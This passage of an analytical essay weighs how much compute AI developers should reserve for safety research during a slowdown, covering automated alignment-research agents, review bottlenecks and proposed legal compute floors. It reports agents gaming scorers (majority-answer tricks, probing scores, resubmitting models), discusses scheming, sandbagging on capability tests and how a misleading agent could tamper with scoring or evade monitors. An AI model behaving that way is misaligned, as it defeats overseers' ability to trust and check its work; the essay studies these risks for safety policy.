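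Some staff will stay and resist. Lipner and Howard write that Microsoft's security pushes seriously disrupted teams' plans and schedules and would have been much harder without active support from top management. Microsoft's developers also knew they would soon return to the same product. Anthropic gave its teams a similar assurance through exit criteria, which reward people for finishing quickly. Alignment research has no obvious end, so a developer would need to set a fixed term or a modest goal, such as one experiment that an experienced supervisor considers useful.

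One proposed standard is that a company that pauses should be able to redirect more than half of its capability researchers to meaningful safety projects. Assuming each experienced alignment researcher can guide three newcomers, that takes one for every six capability researchers. The illustrative company has 100 experienced alignment researchers and 1,000 capability researchers, so it could guide 300 people but would need places for at least 500, which would take 167 supervisors. It could make up part of the difference with checklist work of the kind Microsoft used, if that counts as meaningful. Otherwise it would have to train another 67 supervisors before the pause began, when its capability teams would still want to keep all their staff.

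## Automated researchers: what freed compute could run

A developer with idle chips and too few alignment researchers could use the chips to run AI agents. Anthropic tried this in two experiments in 2026, and both times the agents scored higher than experienced people. The agents also cost so little that, in theory, a modest part of Anthropic's research compute could run thousands of them. How much useful alignment research they would do is much less certain, because both experiments used problems that a computer could score.

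### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is how a weak model can train a stronger one. OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied the problem in 2023.

The weak teacher was a model with half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the student had four billion. The teacher guessed which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and made many mistakes. The agents had to find a way to train the student on those guesses so that it judged new pairs better than the teacher.

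Their score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered:

recovered share = (student − teacher) / (best possible − teacher)

The best possible result is what the student achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the best possible result is 80 percent, a method that brings the student to 70 percent recovers half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these recovered 23 percent. The agents then worked a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 97 percent. Claude usage and model training together cost about $18,000.

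The comparison favors the agents somewhat. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents could try anything. The agents could submit answers to the scoring program without limit, so they could keep whatever happened to score well on that test.

Each agent had its own workspace and could read the others' findings and code. Each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking inside the model or giving some training examples more weight. Agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had.

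Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on other kinds of problems. The better one recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding. The other recovered 75 percent in mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

They then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each example, combined that estimate with the student's own prediction, and trained on the resulting probabilities. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account, it had recovered 78 percent of the gap. If the technical account is right, Anthropic has not reported a production test of the method that reached 97 percent.

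The researchers suspect they were partly to blame. They had asked Sonnet for its opinion in only the simplest way, by making it choose A or B, and its preferences were too weak to correct the labels. But they also say the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. A developer can therefore have agents search with little compute on small models, but it has to set aside much more to find out which results hold on large ones.

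### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a wider range of problems that August in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The ten failures they studied included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), power seeking, leaking private information and giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards). An earlier version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title is more accurate because all ten failures already had public tests.

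Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, write a short paper proposing a method, and train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the other agents could then build on the result. The agents were not allowed to copy good behavior from a stronger model or train on the tests. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, checked their code for violations before each run.

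For each test, the program measured the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. It combined the fractions from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so the agents had to make progress on every test. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53 percent but a geometric mean of zero. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

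Anthropic reports that the agents made progress on all ten failures, closing 26 to 96 percent of the gap. The top methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly held in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to draw out bad behavior. This is better evidence of transfer than the April experiment produced.

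Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had published on at least one of the failures. The team paid each person $150 an hour for up to eight hours to develop a proposal. It then implemented the 30 proposals, which addressed seven of the ten failures, and scored them in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

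Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw a score and could not try again. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen those results would presumably have revised the proposal.

The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so some of its lead was luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 3 points, the highest would score about 8 points above the average. The 28 researchers also may not have been the strongest available. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people at frontier developers might have had more time and resources to develop better ideas.

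The size of the agents' lead over human researchers on deception depends on whether average or best results are compared. The agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20 percent. But Anthropic also says that Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal, so the best human proposal must have been far better than the average one.

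Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's proposal and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that agents need little guidance once people have chosen the problem and how to score the results.

The last part of the study is the closest to a developer's situation in a pause, when it might have a strong model that it has not finished aligning and a weaker one that it already uses every day. The team asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

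That result is impressive, but the team used Petri both as the target and to measure the improvement, and it covered only the ten failures. Anthropic's own training has to deal with many other problems. The team also didn't check whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning, which is how a developer would probably continue training the model after a pause.

### From dollars to agents

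The April experiment cost $22.50 for each hour that an agent worked, including its experiments. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's estimate from the company's filing. That is about $1.37 million an hour, enough to run roughly 60,000 agents day and night at $22.50 each. Ten percent of that compute, enough to raise safety research from 6 to 16 percent of the total, would pay for about 6,000 agents.

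This is a rough ceiling, and the cost per hour could be wrong in either direction. The $18,000 probably includes Claude usage at customer prices, while serving customers costs Anthropic only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Chen and colleagues put inference for one of their agents at about $4 an hour, not counting the chip the agent used for training. So Anthropic might be able to run more than 60,000 agents on experiments of the same size.

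Larger experiments would reduce the number much more. The cost of training on the same data is roughly proportional to model size, and the April student was tiny compared with frontier models. Suppose $10 of the $22.50 paid for the agent's own inference and $12.50 for its experiments.

| Assumption | Cost per agent-hour | Agents, all non-customer compute | Agents, ten percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
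| April experiment | $22.50 | 61,000 | 6,100 |
| Inference at Anthropic's own cost | $14 | 98,000 | 9,800 |
| Experiments cost 10 times as much | $135 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Experiments cost 100 times as much | $1,260 | 1,100 | 110 |

A model 100 times the size of the April student would have 400 billion parameters. If alignment research needs experiments at that scale, ten percentage points of Anthropic's compute would support about as many agents as a large research group has people.

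Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents running at once in August. At $22.50 an hour each, they would cost $675,000 an hour, about half of the estimated total, so a figure in the tens of thousands is at least plausible. Many of those agents do engineering that needs no experiments, and probably cost less.

Another 6,000 agents would add a fifth to the 30,000 that Anthropic already runs, but could more than double the number doing safety research. About 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research went to safety in the July sample week. If agents were divided the same way, 3,600 were doing safety work, and 6,000 more would bring the number to 9,600. A developer that paused capability research could also reassign its existing agents to safety work.

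Claude's role in Anthropic's AI research and development has grown quickly. Anthropic measures this with a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. In August, Anthropic placed 26 percent of the work at AL4, where Claude "leads," completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts the share at less than 1 percent in February, while The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* gives 1 percent for March.

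Anthropic based the measure on internal records such as Slack messages. An AL5 system would also find the problem and implement its solution. Anthropic found no work of that kind.

### Experiments that have to wait for each other

Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. This would require work that can be split into thousands of parts and done at the same time, but in most research, the result of one experiment determines which experiment is worth running next.

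Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes the limit on how much adding agents can speed up a project. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence, N agents speed the project up by a factor of 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N). If 5 percent of the work is sequential, nine agents make the project about 6 times faster, 100 make it 17 times faster, and 6,000 make it only 20 times faster.

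The August experiment depended on this kind of sequence. A team of five agents made about 150 scored attempts on a failure, or about 30 each, and the later attempts improved on the earlier ones. A developer with 150 agents could have made 150 attempts in the first couple of hours, but each would have been an agent's first attempt, with no earlier results to improve on.

Agents can also duplicate one another's work. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods followed a published technique and trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This isn't necessarily a problem when the technique works, and Chen and colleagues found no link between the variety of ideas and the scores. In April, though, different starting points had helped a lot. The August agents all began with a survey of earlier research, which may have served the same purpose, but hundreds of agents working on one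 problem would probably still repeat a lot of work.

A developer could instead spread its agents across many problems. At five per team, 6,000 agents would make 1,200 teams, which would need 1,200 alignment problems with good tests. Wen and colleagues expect designing such tests to replace generating ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research.

Slow experiments would matter most in a short pause. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days on a task. If each experiment took three days, a developer could finish only four in sequence during a two-week pause, however many chips it had. Capability research often gets faster feedback, so alignment research could fall behind even if agents helped both equally.

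### Who checks the results

The August experiment used only a few agents at a time, but they proposed 1,601 methods. If each method took an hour to understand, one person would need 40 working weeks to get through them all.

If a developer ran 6,000 agents and each produced a method every 1.6 hours, about the August rate, they would produce 90,000 methods a day. Having people check one in a hundred, at an hour each, would take 900 hours a day, the work of more than 110 full-time reviewers. Many of the reviewers would have to be experienced alignment researchers, and the developer would also need those researchers to supervise any staff it moved from capability research.

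People have less to review when a test can rank the methods, since they need to read only the best few. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding the agents' solutions than they would have needed to invent them. They doubt that this will last, because they expect agents rewarded only for results to eventually produce ideas that are hard for people to verify.

In coding, agents can already produce work faster than people can check it. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code Claude writes, and The Decoder reports that this has already happened at the company. Automated reviewers help, and Anthropic estimates that its own would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

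Anthropic also uses automated monitors to check its agents for dangerous behavior. Each week in August, the monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review and sent about 50 to people. This lets a small staff oversee the safety of 30,000 agents, but it doesn't establish whether the agents' research is correct.

### Research without a score

A developer deciding whether to resume training has to judge whether its next model would be dangerous, and it can't get the answer from a benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI agents could get this judgment badly wrong even if they were trying to help.

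They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as judging whether a picture contains a bus. But people make systematic mistakes on others, such as deciding whether an honesty test on today's models is evidence about a much stronger one. Alignment research contains many tasks of this harder kind.

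Agents may make these errors harder to find. If a developer trains agents to produce work that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones that people miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming (pursuing a hidden goal) and names the file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

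Correct results can still lead to a false conclusion. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its new model is scheming. It runs ten studies, each of which would clear a scheming model half the time and an honest one every time, and all ten clear the model. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But if they all depend on one assumption and would succeed or fail together, they provide no more evidence than a single study, and the chance is still 33 percent. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, and a large volume of studies makes those shared assumptions hard to spot.

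In most sciences, later experiments expose errors like these. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers may not get that chance, because a mistaken assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone notices the mistake. This is a reason to slow down, but the extra time helps only if someone uses it to find the errors.

Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's research judgment is improving. It picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had made a poor choice, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, rated Claude's choice better than the person's 51 percent of the time for the best version in November 2025 and 64 percent for the best version in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the person had gone wrong, the figures are better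 evidence of Claude's progress than of whether it is better than people. The judge may also share the tested model's blind spots, since both are Claude models.

### Whether to trust the researchers

Agents cheated in both experiments. In April, one noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Others worked out the right answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had foreseen none of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but the agents found new ways to cheat after each fix.

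In August, monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents made little effort to avoid detection and often described the cheating in their reasoning. An agent trying to mislead its developer could tamper with the scoring, or do careful work on everything except the experiments that might expose it.

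Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues that developers should still try to automate alignment research, because human researchers are scarce and slow. If agents accelerate capability research while people do alignment research by hand, safety will fall further behind. This concern is more than hypothetical, since Anthropic's figures show that agents already lead a quarter of its research and that most of their compute goes to capabilities.

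The obvious objection is that a developer would be using systems it can't yet trust to work out how to make such systems trustworthy. If the agents are misaligned, more compute produces more misleading research. People could check it, but they are scarce, and the agents are supposed to replace them.

Carlsmith replies that developers could start with experimental research, where people can check both the results and the process behind them. Agents could then help improve those checks by studying how models generalize, making their reasoning easier to inspect, and looking for ways to detect scheming. Better checks could let developers trust agents with harder problems. Wen and colleagues have a similar hope for their April problem. If a weak supervisor can reliably train a stronger model, people might use the same methods to train agents on research that is hard to judge.

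A developer can also take precautions that don't depend on the agents being honest. AI control researchers test monitoring systems on models they have instructed to cause harm. Monitors that catch these models are more likely to catch an agent that is misaligned by accident. Chen and colleagues suggest having automated researchers work on this problem too, since it has benchmarks.

Bowkis and colleagues would probably accept most of this for work that people can check, but they think the plan fails when somebody has to combine the evidence into a judgment about the next model. Neither better monitoring nor honest agents would guarantee that this judgment is right. They want developers to practice on completed research that the agents have not seen, where people already know the answer.

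A slowdown makes Carlsmith's plan somewhat safer. While the strongest model stays the same, its checkers can learn how it tends to behave without having to start again with a more capable successor every few months. The plan also needs the strongest agents to keep running, which they did not do during OpenAI's September pause.

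## A proposed legal minimum: the AI Futures Project's compute floors

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a US rule that would reserve compute for safety research in advance. Each frontier developer would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it makes public, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra that same month, nobody had reserved the freed chips for safety research.

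These are shares of all compute, and the group offers them only as examples. It worked out all the proposals in about a week and hopes to have a better-tested version within months. It says Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, inspired the safety minimum.

### Where the compute would go

The developer in the first section's ledger uses 30 of its 100 units for customers, 5 for safety research and 65 for capability research. Under these floors, capability research would lose 60 units. Two thirds of those (40 units) would go to customers, and the other 20 would raise safety research fivefold, to 25 units. Anthropic would face a similar change. By rough estimates from its filing, safety research would rise from about 4 to 25 percent of all its compute, while capability research and internal use would fall from about 62 to 5 percent.

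Customers get so much of the compute because the group wants developers to keep earning revenue. Either minimum could slow frontier AI development by itself if high enough, but the group recommends both to balance feasibility and safety. A company with years of fixed chip contracts would find these minimums easier to accept than idle data centers.

The rule works well only if customers want 70 percent of a developer's compute. If the 70 percent applies to the compute a developer uses, the developer can use 3 units for research for every 7 that serve customers. If demand stayed at 30 units, the ledger's developer could run about 13 units of research, with at most 2 for capabilities, and 57 units would sit idle. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve in the first half of 2026, but the floors would roughly double the share of its compute that goes to customers, and Anthropic might have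 to cut prices to sell the added capacity.

A developer could also use customer inference for research. It could have another company generate training data with the developer's own models, count this as customer inference, and then take back the filtered data. Or it could train on records of ordinary customer use. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customer data or anything else they keep from serving customers.

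### A safety minimum that starts at 5 percent

The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough that little harm would follow if a developer effectively spent all of it on capability research. The government would adjust the publication rules until the safety compute seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, and then raise the minimum to something like 25 percent.

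Anthropic already appears to give safety research almost 5 percent of its compute, so at first the rule would mostly change what the company publishes. If the 70 percent customer minimum applied from the first day, a 5 percent safety minimum would leave 25 percent for capability research. That would still be a severe slowdown for the ledger's developer, whose capability research would fall from 65 units to 25, but all 40 freed units would go to customers.

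Somebody would have to decide when safety research was going well enough to justify five times the share. For capabilities, the group reasonably proposes that the government measure the strongest models inside each company with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and change the required shares in response. Developers might train their models to do badly on these tests, but the group thinks auditors could catch this by giving the models some extra training on the tested tasks and by having AI auditors review the company's research. But the group suggests no similar measure of safety progress. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* similarly objects that the group's longer plan for a US–China agreement has no actual decision procedures.

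A developer could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside AI safety nonprofits. This would avoid much of the enforcement problem, since a nonprofit has little reason to do a donor's capability research. But outside groups would struggle to find enough people to use that much compute. A quarter of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was about $2.2 billion, and 5 percent was about $450 million. Donated chips also wouldn't come with access to the donor's strongest models, and developers would presumably donate their oldest chips unless the rule weighted chips by speed.

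### Publication as enforcement

A regulator approving projects one by one would have to decide how to classify work that advances both safety and capabilities, and would usually know less about each project than the company did. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring developers to publish whatever they do with the safety compute, so that auditors mainly have to check that they published it.

By default, developers would publish the results of every workload and all the code, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more in a particular case. The auditors would see the full records and have instructions to make sure developers published any capability progress.

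The group expects publication to remove the incentive to cheat. A company that did capability research on this compute would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Suppose an experiment uses $10 million of compute, and the result is worth $30 million to the company if kept secret but only $4 million once rivals have it too. The company would gain $20 million by keeping the result secret but lose $6 million if it had to publish.

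This argument is weaker than it looks because the floor requires the company to use a quarter of its compute for published research, so it can't save the $10 million. It can only choose between a published capability result worth $4 million and a published safety result that may be worth less to it. Publication makes disguised capability work much less attractive, but some companies would still prefer it to safety research. A company that is behind might not mind sharing its results, but the leader would be helping its rivals catch up. The rule would also need a publication deadline, since a company that could wait six months would keep much of its advantage.

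The group's *AI 2040 transparency plan* makes a longer case for openness and proposes publishing nearly all AI research as part of an international deal. One of its examples is models that write out their reasoning in words that monitors can read. Each company has a reason to look for a more efficient method of reasoning that people can't read, because a rival might find one first. If all research were public, a company could see that no rival was seriously trying, and any advantage it found would immediately spread to its rivals. The domestic floors would not achieve this, because developers could still search for such a method in secret with their remaining 5 percent.

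Publication would also help people outside the companies. According to the transparency plan, most people who could do alignment research lack access to the latest models and evidence. An outside evaluator writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, currently have to justify in advance why each piece of information they want to share bears on misalignment. If publication were the default, the company would have to justify keeping information secret.

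### What publication would cost

The AI Futures Project admits that too much openness could make safety research less useful. If developers had to publish everything, they might keep their production models, code and algorithms out of safety experiments to prevent leaks. Their safety teams would then study stand-ins, and those results don't always carry over to the real systems, as Anthropic found in its April 2026 production test.

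The exceptions are meant to prevent this, but a company will often most want to withhold the code that would help its competitors, so an auditor has to decide whether the code a researcher asks to withhold contains capability progress. Publication was supposed to make that kind of judgment unnecessary. Still, judging a limited number of disputed cases is easier than classifying all of a company's research.

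Companies might also choose safety projects that make them look good. The transparency plan warns of "safety theater," in which developers avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests of their own models' misbehavior, because they could not hide the results. This seems a serious risk for a quota. A developer could use 25 percent of its compute on large experiments unlikely to embarrass it and publish all the code. Letting developers delay publishing embarrassing results might help, but the public would also learn of the danger later.

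Chinese developers could also read the published research. The group argues for slowing US companies partly because Chinese companies would then have worse models and algorithms to copy. In the transparency plan, the group guesses that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak if nearly all research were public, compared with about 14 percent under its strictest secrecy. This is partly why its domestic proposal makes only safety research public.

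### Auditors, and a version without publication

The AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify the customer share if penalties were harsh enough. It would prefer auditors from the government or independent organizations, with the same access as a privileged employee. The auditors would check that inference described as serving customers really did so, and that the company was not training on data from it.

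Compute floors would first need agreed rules for counting compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two sets of public guidelines and said that questions about which activities to count remained unresolved. The paper covered the thresholds at which regulation starts to apply, but a percentage rule would raise the same questions about every chip a company uses.

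Small errors also matter more when the capability share is only 5 percent. If the 6 percent error that Dean and Larsen expect from a robust audit is a share of the whole fleet, a developer could more than double its capability research, from 5 to 11 percent of the fleet, without the auditors noticing. The auditors could still be sure that the share had fallen far below 65 percent.

The group also describes a version in which safety research stays private. Auditors would confirm that the compute is used for safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from using any capability insights in its frontier models. The government would then adjust the floor based on that estimate. Companies could keep using production models and code in the experiments, but auditors would have to make difficult judgments that publication mostly avoids. The group calls this version competitive with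 the one it prefers.

Its modelling gives some idea of how much would depend on their estimate. The group assumes that using 25 percent of compute for safety research advances capabilities as much as using another 5 percent for direct capability research, which brings the effective capability share to 10 percent. If half of the safety work's value spilled over, rather than a fifth, the effective share would be 17.5 percent. Even a complete ban on direct capability research would leave it at 15 percent, so the government would have to raise the customer minimum to bring it back to 10 percent.

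### What the model of the slowdown assumes

The group ran this version of the floors, with an effective capability share of 10 percent, through its own model of AI progress. The rule starts when companies reach the Automated Coder, the group's term for the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Members of the group give median dates for this between 2027 and 2030. The model then forecasts progress using the median assumptions of either Kokotajlo or his colleague Eli Lifland, so the results depend on their judgment.

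The AI Futures Project reports that with any fixed percentage, most of the extra time comes at relatively low capability levels. The group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and stronger AI agents could do more of the safety research. Its nine-month rule for models used in AI research instead leads to faster progress early and slower progress later in the group's projections.

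A percentage limit also becomes less restrictive as a company buys chips. If the ledger's developer tripled its fleet every year, roughly as OpenAI did in 2025, 5 percent of the fleet would equal the original 65 units in a little over two years. Better algorithms and agents would also get more out of each chip. The group would change the percentages as measured capabilities rose, but a 5 percent share leaves little room for further cuts.

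For these reasons, the AI Futures Project would ideally move from compute floors to limits on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's operations, and the law might require each company to keep its estimated chance of causing an existential catastrophe below, for example, 1 percent per month. A company could then go faster where it had good evidence of safety. Unlike a compute floor, a risk limit would also give it a reason to withdraw a model it caught misbehaving. But the estimates would rest on the assessors' judgment. Companies would press assessors to find less risk, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. Favoritism would be easier to see with compute floors, because the same percentages would apply to every company.

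In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz prefers limits based on safety evidence but finds a minimum for safety compute appealing as a complement. He leaves open what the numbers should be and sees obvious problems in defining what counts as safety compute.

### A pause that leaves no compute for safety

The AI Futures Project would probably begin with its simplest pause, a customer minimum of 100 percent. Developers could then use no compute for safety research, not even for a small experiment on a finished model. An outside safety group could still test public models as a customer, but it could not train them. The company's own alignment researchers could work only on theory and with old results.

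The group accepts this because the pause would be easy to enforce. If every working chip has to serve customers, nobody needs to decide what counts as safety research or estimate its spillover. The group believes the US government could impose such a pause with almost no preparation. It would like to include a safety minimum if possible, but expects this to complicate enforcement. So it treats the pause as a stopgap until the government can run a system that lets training resume, and it might skip the pause if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far away.

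That is defensible for a few weeks, when safety teams could do little with a sudden increase in chips, but it gets harder to justify as the pause continues. Felipe Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, argues that even a six-month pause may gain little if it comes too early, because chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause and developers make up much of the lost ground afterwards. He thinks the useful time to pause is when models are close enough to being dangerous that researchers can study the danger directly. A pause that came earlier and also stopped safety research would have very little benefit.

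### Other proposed amounts

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This is a share of money, so it includes salaries, and "ethical use" covers more than safety research as defined here. If the ledger's developer applied the same fraction to its 70 units of research compute, safety would get 23, nearly as much as under the AI Futures Project's floors. But capability research would keep 47 units, compared with 5 under the floors, so it would slow much less.

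| Rule | Customers | Safety research | Capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the ledger) | 30 | 5 | 65 |
| 100 percent customer inference | Up to 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 percent for customers, 5 percent for safety | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for safety | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| A third of research compute for safety | 30 | 23 | 47 |
| Calero's cap | No limit | No minimum | Up to the cap |

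Calero would limit the total compute each company can use for research in a year, though he doesn't give a figure. A tax would rise as a company approached the limit, and a separate cap on single training runs would stop it from putting its whole allowance into one model. Because the limit is an amount rather than a percentage, it would not grow automatically as the company bought chips.

Calero's limit appears to cover safety research as well, so a company under pressure could use its entire allowance for capability work. He relies on a reward to prevent this. A company could use more research compute if it won approval for a safety case showing that it can manage faster progress. This would encourage safety research that produces convincing evidence, whereas a company could meet a floor with any safety research that uses enough chips. The reward would do less to encourage long-term work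 that can't yet support a safety case.

Calero's cap would require someone to separate research from other uses of compute, though not safety research from capability research. He would count any compute a company controls, including services it buys from other companies, if the output helps its research. To evade the cap, a company might relabel research as inference or split itself into several smaller companies. As a rough check, a regulator could subtract customer inference from the company's total compute.

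IFP would wait until automated research crosses a risk threshold, and it does not specify how much should go to safety work. It asks how the freed resources would be best used and whether the US government should try to influence that use at all. It also wants to avoid creating a regulator that a government is likely to misuse. The AI Futures Project is more willing to act early. Its members disagree about whether aggressive limits would be good today, but they all want to try moderate ones now, including a minimum share of compute for safety, set between 5 and 20 percent.

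### One author's odds for a ten-year slowdown

A US-only rule probably could not last ten years. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months, and estimates that China would need around a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying them. A longer slowdown would need an agreement with China, which the group describes in a scenario called *AI 2040*. Its recommended path, Plan A, would delay superintelligence until around 2040.

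One of the scenario's authors puts the chance of a "great future" at 95 percent under a well-executed ten-year Plan A, 50 percent under a ten-year slowdown that applies strict compute caps uniformly, even to safety research, and 20 percent with no slowdown. These are personal judgments, not measurements, and other people who worry about AI would give very different numbers.

The 45-point difference between the two slowdowns can't be attributed to exempting safety research alone, because the cases differ in many other ways. In the well-managed version, developers keep building somewhat stronger models to help with alignment, and they accept less efficient designs that are easier to make safe. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* also lists publication of nearly all frontier research, comparable AI capabilities in several countries, and a way to destroy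 chips built after the deal if it collapses. The author doesn't say how many points he would give to each.

By his estimates, a crude slowdown would also help a lot, raising the odds from 20 to 50 percent without any exemption for safety research. But he warns that a premature or badly run slowdown could do net harm by using up political support and letting chips accumulate for a faster race afterwards.

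The 95 percent presumably assumes that the agreement holds. Another of the scenario's authors thinks an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years. If a breakdown brought the odds back to 20 percent, an attempt at Plan A would have a 57.5 percent chance of success, only a little better than the figure for the uniform slowdown, which could also break down.

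### Whether any law sets a floor

No US law had set a minimum for safety compute by August 2026, and none appears to have done so since. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. But it found no law or proposal that required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. A rule on how much compute developers must use for safety would go further than any of them.

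California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan and a report on each released model. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill does not prescribe particular standards for the plans. A developer could comply while giving safety research 1 percent of its compute, as long as it described its practices accurately.

Some of what a floor would need already exists. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, found that most of them protect whistleblowers and many require developers to report incidents. The voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments are among those that don't protect whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would add a public federal register of large frontier developers and a yearly review of whether AI auditors remain independent of the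 companies they audit. The register would at least identify the companies a floor should apply to.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post disputes the claim that the government could act today. No existing statute mentions how companies divide their compute. The president might try emergency economic powers, but the Supreme Court has ruled that the relevant law does not authorize peacetime tariffs, and the reader expects judges to be equally skeptical of this use. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct industry to make more of something, while a compute floor would make companies do less. The reader estimates that passing a new law and writing the regulations under it would take four to six years, and the Automated Coder would probably arrive before then.

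Another reader replies that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after September 11, 2001, and that the government already blocks the release of some models without a specific law. A frightened government can act that quickly, but rules for publication, exceptions and auditing would still be hard to write in a few days, so an emergency law would be more likely to impose the simple pause than the floors.

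Auditors would also need legal powers. A third commenter points out that METR's employee-level access at Anthropic is voluntary, and that a company could withdraw such access just as an audit began to constrain its training. Bank examiners have access by law, and the commenters suggest something similar for AI. Without such a law, companies could still try a 5 percent minimum voluntarily. The group wants them to do so with the government's help, mainly because nobody has yet worked out in practice how much of the research the companies could publish.
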